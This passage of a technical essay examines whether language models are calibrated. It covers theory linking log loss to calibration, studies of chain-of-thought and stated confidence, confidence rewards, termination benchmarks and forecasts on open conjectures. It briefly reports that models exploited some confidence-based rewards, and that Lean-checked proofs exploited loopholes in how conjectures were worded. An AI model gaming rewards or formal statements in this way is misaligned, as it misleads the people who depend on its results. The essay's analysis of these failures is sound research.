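Suppose that whenever a model gives its top answer 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Treat each question as having two outcomes, the top answer and anything else. The average loss in nats is

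$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its 70% to 60% in all these cases, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

which saves about 0.023 nats per question. The saving is the same with many possible wrong answers, if their probabilities all rise in proportion.

The general argument has several steps, and only the first has a complete proof. Let *v* be the model's confidence in its top answer, and let *y* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correction multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^{\tau(v)}$ and then rescales, where τ is any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. For a very small correction, the average loss falls at a rate proportional to

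$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(v)\,(y - v)\big]$$

If the model is perfectly calibrated, *y* − *v* averages zero at every level of confidence, so this rate is zero whatever τ is. The loss is convex, so a larger correction can't lower it either. If the model is miscalibrated at some level, a τ with the right sign there lowers the loss. So the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers the loss.

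An approximate version of the theorem implies that a model with calibration error ε could lower its log loss by at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats per question. For an error of 0.1, the possible reduction is at least 0.02 nats, but for an error of 0.02 it may be as little as 0.0008. Pretraining therefore provides little incentive to remove small errors.

The second step is to assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is weaker than assuming that the model is close to the best possible predictor, and it has some theoretical support. In 2024 Jarosław Błasiok, Nakkiran and others proved that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from those corrections. But the theorem is about the best network of a given size, which gradient descent may not find.

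The assumption also has to hold for each kind of question separately. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over all text, and Li and Teng's bound shows how badly a model with low average loss can do on rare material. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this requirement and think it is plausibly met for datasets that resemble a reasonable share of the training text. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often contains the wrong answer.

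The same account explains why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. People who train classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate falls, even while the loss on new images is rising. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

### Correcting an answer before writing it

The last step is to identify which corrections are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread any correction over its token choices, starting with the first.

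In the example above, lowering 70% to 60% means multiplying the probability of every response with the top answer by about 0.64 before rescaling. Suppose the model can begin its response in two ways, each with probability 50%. After the first opening it reaches its top answer 90% of the time, and after the second 50% of the time. The weight of each opening changes by a factor of

$$1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g$$

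where *g* is the chance of ending at the top answer after that opening. The factors are about 0.68 and 0.82, so after rescaling, the model should choose the first opening about 45% of the time instead of 50%. It can make this adjustment only if it can already estimate the 90% and the 50%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can compute such chances at every point in its response, a small additional circuit is enough to apply the correction. They haven't proved that training would find the circuit.

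When a model answers in a few words, its first tokens are more or less the answer, so the probability of each answer is easy to estimate. With a chain of thought, hundreds of tokens may come before the answer. To adjust the probabilities for its first token correctly, the model would have to predict the result of a calculation it has not yet done. The adjustment is no longer easy, because the model is logically uncertain about its own output.

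The correction can't be left until the end of the model's reasoning, because by then the text usually points to a single answer, and the probability of the final tokens is close to one whether or not the reasoning is sound. The uncertainty is in which chain of thought the model writes.

### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
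- Further training by reinforcement learning or on human preferences can break calibration, because it no longer minimizes log loss.
- A chain of thought can break calibration, because the model cannot tell at the start what it will conclude.

Others had already suggested versions of all three, so these are less severe tests than entirely new predictions would have been. But the results fit. The calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern:

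| Model and answer style | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, few words | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, few words | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

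An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. This is suspicious, because these models solve many such problems when they reason. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a few words, and the researchers discarded responses that were too long. Some of the error may therefore come from the format of the remaining answers, which makes the fourth row weaker evidence than it looks.

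Training on correctness produces overconfidence. Suppose that, on a model's evidence, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers in those proportions. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is highest, at 0.6, when it always gives the first answer. Its most common answer then makes up 100% of its responses but has an accuracy of 60%.

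Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage to isolate the effect of the objective. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second was trained further on example answers, still with log loss, and the third was then trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This supports the view that the change of objective causes the miscalibration, rather than further training in itself, though the comparison covers only one lineage.

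With a chain of thought, base models were instead underconfident. On GSM8K, a model might reach the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and make various mistakes in the other 20. Its confidence in that answer is then 60%, but the most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models using a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

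Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism most directly by checking whether models that can predict their own answers are also calibrated. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce, straight from the question, the original model's mixture of right and wrong answers. Across the 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K, the adapters that matched well belonged to well-calibrated models. The chain-of-thought cases had large mismatches and large calibration errors, as did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The size of the mismatch therefore predicts calibration, and measuring it doesn't require an answer key. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and direct answers, so we can't be sure how well the mismatch would predict differences in calibration within either group.

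### Easy corrections as traders

The correction corresponds to a trader in logical induction. If a model's 70% answers are right 60% of the time, a trader who sells one-dollar contracts on them at 70 cents gains 10 cents per contract on average. The correspondence is exact for traders who look only at the model's confidence. Let τ(*v*) be the number of contracts such a trader buys at price *v*, counting sales as negative. The trader's average profit is then $\mathbb{E}[\tau(v)(y-v)]$, the same expression that gives the rate at which a correction reduces the loss. The theorem therefore also means that a model is calibrated if and only if none of these traders can profit on average.

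Nakkiran and colleagues do not mention logical induction. They derive their result from work in 2023 and 2024 on when minimizing a loss produces calibration, which is closely related to multicalibration. The two theories also differ in what they guarantee:

- Nakkiran and colleagues' result concerns an average over a dataset, and questions on which the model is too confident can offset others on which it is not confident enough. A logical inductor's guarantee concerns a single sequence of sentences.
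- A language model should withstand corrections that are easy for it to learn, and nobody has an exact definition of "easy". A logical inductor withstands every polynomial-time trader, including those that study the sentence or compare its price with the prices of related sentences.
- The evidence is about particular trained models, with calibration errors that one can measure. Logical induction describes only a limit.

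The mechanism also covers only the probability of the top answer. To be calibrated over the whole distribution of answers, the model would have to withstand far more corrections, and Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many for a model to learn. The mechanism does not make a model's answers to different questions cohere either.

Calibration fails with chain of thought because of another difference. In logical induction, traders can see the price of every sentence before they trade. For a reasoning model, the corresponding quantity is the probability that its chain of thought will end in a particular answer, which isn't available until someone samples chains of thought. A correction that depends on this probability is hard to learn because the probability is hard to compute.

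### What reasoning models state about their confidence

Sampling 50 long answers takes a lot of compute, so many studies instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The argument about log loss gives no reason to expect that percentage to be right. Pretraining teaches a model to predict how confident a writer would claim to be, which need not match how often the model is right.

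In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per problem from three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B) on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses gave a confidence below 50%. The stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

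Larger models have shown similar overconfidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models often gave confidence levels above 85% for wrong answers. Calibration looked good on easy benchmarks, where high confidence is usually justified, and poor on graduate-level science and obscure facts. Claude was the best calibrated overall. Little of the test was mathematics, and the results may not hold for the far more capable models of late 2026.

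*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that overconfidence grew with difficulty on a set of questions with four difficulty levels. Reasoning models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy better than that of other models. It was also finer-grained, with reasoning models giving a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases, against 91.4% for non-reasoning models.

The confidence a model states can differ sharply from the confidence implied by its sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' study included the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the same model to state its confidence in answers to mathematics problems and found a calibration error of 0.39. The prompts and problems also differed, but a gap this large suggests that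 a model's samples can contain information about its reliability that its stated percentage leaves out.

### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could reason. On average over the benchmarks, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5% from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest. On SimpleQA, where reasoning does little to supply a fact the model doesn't know, accuracy hardly rose and calibration error increased.

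Mei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Their main evidence is that calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude on the questions that the model got wrong at every setting. But this comparison includes only failures. Even a well-calibrated reasoner becomes more confident as it thinks longer, including about some answers that are wrong. The results on SimpleQA are better evidence because they include every question.

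Mei and colleagues gave each model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of that model and asked it to find flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that some reasoning improves calibration but more makes it worse, because a model commits early to a hypothesis and its later reasoning reinforces it. Their evidence, from testing Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, is weak. The reported calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, instead of rising as predicted. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every setting. Calibration error is never smaller than that difference, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right if they describe the same answers.

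### Agreement after long reasoning

A large benchmark seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' result on chain of thought. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 post-trained models, some of which wrote thousands of tokens per answer. Of the four measures of confidence they compared, only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. The other three included stated confidence and the probability the model gave to its own answer being true.

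Much of the conflict comes from the two studies measuring different things. Müller and colleagues summarize calibration mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across levels of confidence. If answers with shares of 60%, 80% and 100% are right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, the correlation is perfect, but the model is still underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of error on GSM8K. Müller and colleagues also judged calibration from plotted curves, which they describe as well aligned, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of an answer's share. If the true share is 70%, the estimate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 50 samples.

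For multiple-choice questions, they also asked the model about each option separately, so each sample was a yes-or-no judgement. They left base models out of this part of the study. For post-trained Qwen3 models, Nakkiran and colleagues' figures were far better with a chain of thought, at 0.10 to 0.15, than without one. The studies' results are therefore consistent with sampled answers being the most useful signal from a post-trained model that reasons, even though the shares are not accurate probabilities. Agreement among samples also doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

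Müller and colleagues separately tested the probabilities that models give to the labels A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all the probability on one label, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek R1 spread the probability more widely. These models also considered several options in their chains of thought, but the study can't show that this caused the difference.

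### Rewarding accurate confidence

If rewarding only correct answers damages calibration, a different reward might repair it. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer and used the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals

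$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. When *p* is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.2.

A reward based on log loss can fail here, although it too favours the true probability for any given answer. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% gives an expected reward of

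$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$$

The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, because that earns exactly 0. The Brier reward avoids this incentive because its penalty never exceeds 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied a wider family of rewards that combine correctness with confidence, and found that models exploited some of them on practical datasets.

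Damani and colleagues point out that whether an answer is correct is already determined once the model has given it, but a predictor with limited computation may still be uncertain. Their reward thus trains a model to express its logical uncertainty as a number. On three sets of mathematics problems, training Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.26, and adding the Brier term reduced it to 0.10. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, adding the term reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%.

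Training on correctness alone had also reduced the error on mathematics, from the base model's 0.39, probably because the model solved more problems while its stated confidence stayed high. Its confidence did not become a better guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the base model was more confident in the right one 56% of the time, and the trained model 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

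Later work found that the Brier reward has limits. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek R1 with several rewards. Their own method adds a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance of a right answer. During training, they interrupt the reasoning at several points and force the model to answer, to measure how often it is right. The reward is larger if the probe's estimate is higher at the points where the model is more often right than at the others. The calibration errors below are for MATH-500, a standard benchmark, and for two years of AIME, a harder American competition.

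| Reward | Source of the confidence | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Probe | 0.132 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| Correctness only | Probe | 0.203 | 0.108 | 0.195 |
| Correctness and Brier score | Stated by the model | 0.065 | 0.243 | 0.321 |
| Correctness and probe margin | Probe | 0.133 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

The Brier reward gave the best result on the easiest test and the worst on the two hard ones, where the model was overconfident. But only this method used the model's stated confidence, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of how confidence was measured. The rows that use a probe are easier to compare. In those, training on correctness increased the error on all three tests, although on MATH-500 the probe's estimates were too low.

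Wang, Luo and colleagues explain why the Brier reward struggles on hard problems. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries. If the model states the confidence value *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and *J* is the average reward over all values. A model that states 30% once in 1,000 responses therefore hardly learns to state it more often, even where 30% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks than on the easier one, and its average confidence only 9.7% lower.

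To fix this, they add a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each problem and give each response a target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and 1 if the response is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, so the average over all 50 is still 60%. They then balance the training examples so that low and high targets are equally common. The model learns to state a confidence for every response but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

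Across 16 benchmarks, starting from this stage improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar. The success rate in the targets comes from sampling the model's own answers, much like the shares in Nakkiran and colleagues' study. So this stage trains the model to state a quantity that, according to Nakkiran and colleagues, pretraining makes accurate only when the model can predict its answer.

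## How well do models judge computations and conjectures before the answer is known?

Logical induction is mainly about assigning probabilities to results that a reasoner has not computed and perhaps never could. A language model is in that position when someone asks it whether a program will ever stop, what a program will print, or whether an open conjecture is true. When a model works through a competition problem, by contrast, it has usually finished the calculation before it gives its confidence.

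### Will this program stop?

SV-COMP is a yearly competition for software that checks other software. In one category, entrants must determine whether a C program stops on every possible input. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 programs in this category from 2025. The programs average about 6,000 tokens, and about 66% of them always stop.

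A correct "always stops" earns 2 points. A correct "can run forever" earns 1 point if the model also supplies valid evidence, and nothing otherwise. "Unknown" earns nothing. A wrong "can run forever" loses 16 points, and a wrong "always stops" loses 32.

These penalties turn the competition into a test of confidence. If a program has probability *p* of always stopping, the verdict "always stops" earns on average

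$$2p - 32(1-p)$$

points, which is positive only if *p* is above 94%. The threshold for the opposite verdict is the same if the evidence is sure to be valid, and higher otherwise. A forecaster who knew only the base rate of 66% should therefore answer "unknown" every time. Calling every program terminating would lose nearly 10 points per program.

Sultan and colleagues sampled 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. The first used a single answer picked at random. The second used ten answers, ignored any that were "unknown", and kept the verdict only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise it recorded "unknown". CWM in the table is Code World Model, an open model from Meta trained on line-by-line records of running Python programs.

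| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | Programs without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The three best specialised verifiers, PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE, scored 3,685, 3,334 and 2,219 out of a possible 4,079, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third with ten answers. The two models were not official entrants and ran under different computing limits. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so their scores probably understate what models can do in late 2026.

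Qwen3-32B answered "unknown" only 2% of the time, but its ten answers conflicted on 23% of the programs, and abstaining on those raised its score by more than 2,600 points. As with science and mathematics questions, agreement between samples gives information about reliability that can't be obtained from a single answer. This does not establish that the model is calibrated. Testing calibration would require checking whether programs that get seven votes in ten for "always stops" do always stop about 70% of the time, but the published scores depend only on whether the vote was unanimous.

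Models do much better when they reason before answering. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, built a smaller test of whether models can tell if a program stops, using 230 Python programs, half of which do. To get credit for saying that a program runs forever, a model had to name an input on which it was still running after five seconds. The team's model, also called CWM, scored 37% when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B scored 49% and 94%. Without reasoning, neither model beat the 50% that always answering "stops" would score, partly because they had to name an input.

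Termination is undecidable, but that doesn't limit how well a model can do on a finite list of programs, least of all one whose answers the examiners already know. The Meta team had expected the test to be hard because of undecidability.

### Right verdicts without valid proofs

The evidence that a program can run forever is a graph of program states, called a witness, containing a cycle the program can repeat endlessly. Suppose a program takes a whole number *i* as input and repeats a loop while *i* is between −5 and 5. Each pass moves *i* one step closer to 0. Once *i* reaches 0 it stays there, so the loop never ends. A witness for this program has to include a path into the loop and the state *i* = 0, which leads back to itself. Sultan and colleagues used UAutomizer to check the witnesses.

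UAutomizer accepted a witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of non-termination. The figure was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its rejected witnesses failed because of their content. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the competition accepts a witness if any one of several checkers does. To maximize its expected score, a model with a witness accepted for 41% of its correct verdicts should claim non-termination only when it is at least 97.5% sure.

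The other 59% of those verdicts were not necessarily guesses, because writing a correct witness graph for a long program is hard even for someone who has seen why it loops. Length seems to matter a lot. The programs averaged about 4,900 tokens when GPT-5 got both the verdict and the witness right, compared with about 10,400 when it got only the verdict right. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct witness 80% of the time. When Sultan and colleagues asked instead for a formula describing the inputs on which the program runs forever, it was right 87% of the time, and 77% of the time on another 40 programs involving products and squares.

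CWM also gave a valid witness but the wrong formula for the program with the loop between −5 and 5. It answered *i* = 0, although the program runs forever for every starting value from −5 to 5.

Nobody knows how large the gap is for programs that always stop, because the scoring doesn't require evidence for them. The usual way to prove that a program stops is to find a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that never goes below zero and gets smaller on every pass through a loop. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses language models to generate these functions.

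A logical inductor can also assign high probability to a theorem before it finds a proof, so by that standard a correct verdict without a proof is not a failure. But a model that had only learned which loops tend to be infinite could also give correct verdicts without being able to prove them.

### Predicting output without running the program

The CRUXEval benchmark tests whether models can say what short Python functions return for given inputs. CWM got 66.6% right when it answered directly and 94.3% when it reasoned first, using an average of 1,164 tokens. When it wrote out the value of every variable, line by line, it got 87.7% right with less than half as many tokens. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model got 88% right on 50 CRUXEval programs when it answered directly and 98% when it reasoned step by step. On 85 programs from another benchmark, the figures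 were 89% and 100%.

A direct answer comes closest here to a judgement made before the computation, although the network's layers can do some of the computing. Training on records of other programs being run improves such judgements. When the Meta team added these records to the training data for a model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. A logical inductor learns in a similar way, from the results of finished computations, but so does any learner that generalizes from examples.

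*Trusting the Tool* also examined where step-by-step reasoning goes wrong. Of 1,257 factual claims in the model's reasoning, 337 were about the program's structure, and all of those were correct. The errors were in claims about values that arose as the program ran, such as a miscounted length. Of these claims, 3.0% were wrong on CRUXEval and 0.4% on the other benchmark.

Even these error rates matter in long computations. If errors are independent, 100 claims in a row are all correct 67% of the time at an error rate of 0.4% per claim, and about 5% of the time at 3%. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that accuracy dropped significantly as the number of decisions on the program's path rose to three, though Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not decline. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports accuracies on step-by-step arithmetic procedures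 from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 56% for Kimi K2.5.

These figures measure accuracy. A well-calibrated model would also become less confident as a computation got longer, and the studies of output prediction do not establish whether models do this.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) provides some evidence from a different kind of task. It gave models up to 70 tool calls to fix a software problem, and after each call asked for the probability that they would succeed. In the early steps, the Claude Sonnet models' estimates became better at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but later the estimates became worse at this than they had been at the start. This happened because confidence rose quickly on the tasks the models solved and slowly on those they failed.

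So confidence tended to rise whatever the outcome. Suppose a model starts at 60% on every task and climbs to 90% on the half it will solve and 70% on the half it will fail. Its average has gone from 60% to 80%, and a trader could have bought at the start and sold at the end. A logical inductor learns not to leave that opportunity open. This is a real departure from the ideal, though these are agentic coding tasks in which the model also learns new facts about the software along the way. (A Bayesian's confidence shouldn't drift predictably in that case either.)

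### Digits nobody can compute

The tests so far use questions that a model can answer with enough work. When an answer is out of reach, such as a remote digit of π, a logical inductor uses the base rate, which is itself unproved. Mathematicians widely believe that the digits of π behave like random ones, but *Digits of pi* (2025) explains that they have proved little about the infinite sequence except that it never settles into a repeating pattern.

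There seems to be no published test of a language model on remote digits or similar quantities. Such a test would take little compute, but π is not the best choice because a model that knew nothing would give each of the ten digits 10%, just as a well-calibrated model would.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), a forerunner of logical induction, gives an algorithm for sequences of sentences whose truth looks like tosses of a biased coin, and proves that its probabilities converge to the coin's bias. The test is named after Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers the first digit is a 1 about 30% of the time and a 9 less than 5% of the time. Nobody can compute the first digit of a tower of ten 3s (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on), so a good bounded reasoner should spread its probability over the possible digits according to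 Benford's law. It should be nearly certain that the last digit is a 7, which takes a few lines to prove because the last digits of powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1.

A model could still pass by recalling Benford's law from a textbook. A stricter test would use an invented rule that scrambles its input and outputs a 1 in, say, 23% of cases, with a hidden exception such as a 0 for every seventh case. The model would get a few hundred computed cases, then questions about inputs too large for it to process. It should put the chance of a 1 at 23% for most of these inputs and at nearly 0% for every seventh. Sampling the model many times would also show whether its answers match its stated probability, since a model that gives 23% might still answer 0 every time.

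### A match with logical induction, or just good learning?

The halting theorems for logical inductors concern an infinite list of programs, each with a fixed input. SV-COMP uses a finite list and tests whether each program halts on every input, which is the kind of statement logical inductors handle worst. Because the theorems are about limits, no score on 2,328 programs could confirm or refute them. Such a score can only help test whether models behave in ways characteristic of a logical inductor.

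Most of the results above do not distinguish a logical inductor from an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier would also be expected to judge termination without running the program, improve after seeing more finished computations, and make more mistakes on longer programs. In 2022, Yoav Alon and Cristina David predicted termination with graph neural networks, without using language models or any theory of logical uncertainty. The SV-COMP programs and their labels are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Renaming the variables and functions in Meta's Python test did not lower scores, which is evidence against simple recall, but the models may still have learned to recognise common kinds of loop.

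Stronger evidence would come from asking a model for the probabilities of related statements about the same program, such as that it stops within a thousand steps, within a billion steps, or ever. Each probability should be at least as high as the one before. If the program runs forever but can't be proved to, a logical inductor comes to treat the last two statements differently. A classifier trained only on the labels "stops" and "runs forever" isn't trained to make that distinction. One could also take a slow program known to output 0, 1 or 2 and check whether the probabilities of the three outputs sum to one. Termination studies have so far collected only verdicts on whether programs stop, which aren't enough for these checks.

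Another characteristic property is unbiasedness, and a study of open conjectures happens to test something very close to it.

### Which conjectures can a model solve?

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model made the list on August 12, 2026, gave a probability for each conjecture, and worked on them until September 1. The researchers later excluded eight conjectures that were already solved and five that had no clear true-or-false statement.

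| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved 9. That is a remarkable amount of new mathematics for under three weeks. The forecast was terrible, with a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and gave 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

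The ranking was more useful. In 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, counting ties as half, the model had rated the solved one higher. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or above, and 5 of the other 70. However, there were only nine successes, some of which share a proof, and Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish that the model put the same effort into each problem.

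The choice of problems probably made the overconfidence look worse than it would on a random list. When a model's estimates are noisy and it keeps only the high ones, many of those are high by mistake. The forecasts are still biased, though, because unbiased forecasts must stay accurate on average under any efficient selection rule based on the model's own probabilities, including "choose the conjectures I rate above 50%". A logical inductor meets this standard only in the long run and after feedback, whereas the model made all its forecasts before it had any results from the list. It would be fairer to tell the model how the first 50 conjectures turned out and then ask about the rest.

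The most common mistake was to treat a promising reduction as nearly a proof. For example, the model estimated an 85% chance of settling a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, but it got no further than reducing the problem to the signs of two explicit numbers.

Some valid proofs in the study don't support the intended verdict. All nine solutions passed the proof checker Lean, although some assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain. Two more Lean-checked answers counted as failures because they exploited gaps in the wording. One conjecture was about an equation with a parameter *a*, and the model refuted it by setting *a* to 0, which made the equation true of everything. Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one.

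### Is the conjecture true?

A model's chance of solving a conjecture is different from the probability that the conjecture is true. A model may be 99% sure that a statement is true and have no idea how to prove it. Logical induction is mostly about the probability that a statement is true, and 2026 would have been a good year to test it. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) lists several conjectures that language models settled that year. In May a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart, and which most mathematicians had believed. In July a model proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, on when a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse, came the same month. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved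 math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day.

There seems to be no public record of a language model giving a numerical probability for any of these four before the answer was known. The nearest thing is a vote in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, where six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose between "true", "false" and "impossible to prove" for the Riemann hypothesis. All six chose "true", but calibration can't be scored from votes. Human forecasters did give probabilities. On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasts gave a combined 92% that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100. That forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.0064,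 but it covers only one question.

Repeating expert opinion would not have worked so well on all four conjectures. Suppose a forecaster gave 50% to the Jacobian conjecture, on which mathematicians were divided, and 92% to each of the others. Its Brier score would be 0.28, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout, entirely because the consensus was wrong about the unit-distance conjecture. Four conjectures are far too few to judge a forecaster by, but they show why a test needs cases where the consensus was wrong.

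A model might also do better than the consensus by looking at the reasons for it. Timothy Gowers argues in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?* that mathematicians judge how probable a statement is by judging whether there is likely to be a reason for it to be true, since a surprising statement will not be true without one. A million confirmed cases should then count for less when a simple heuristic would predict them anyway.

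Suitable lists of conjectures already exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has 68 with no known proof as of August 2026, and accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 conjectures about integer sequences, all written in Lean, and found that language models could settle 147 of them at up to \$50 per attempt. An open-weight model whose training ended before those 147 solutions appeared can't have seen them, so one could ask it today for the probability that each conjecture is true and score the answers at once. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the conjectures it rates near 70% should be true. If it rated all 147 near 70%, they would be enough to estimate the true share to within about 4 percentage points, and so to detect serious overconfidence. The estimates would be rougher if its ratings were spread over several levels of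 confidence.

Settled conjectures are not a random sample, because a small counterexample may be much easier to find than a proof. The model should therefore estimate how likely a conjecture is to be true if anyone settles it by a given date, as in the Metaculus question. To test coherence, it should also be asked separately about each conjecture's negation and some of its known consequences. Its score should be compared with those of two simple forecasters, one that always gives the share of similar conjectures that turned out true and one that repeats what experts believed. A model that beat both would have learned something about unproved mathematics beyond the base rate and expert opinion.

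## Can a standard that no machine can meet advise a machine that exists?

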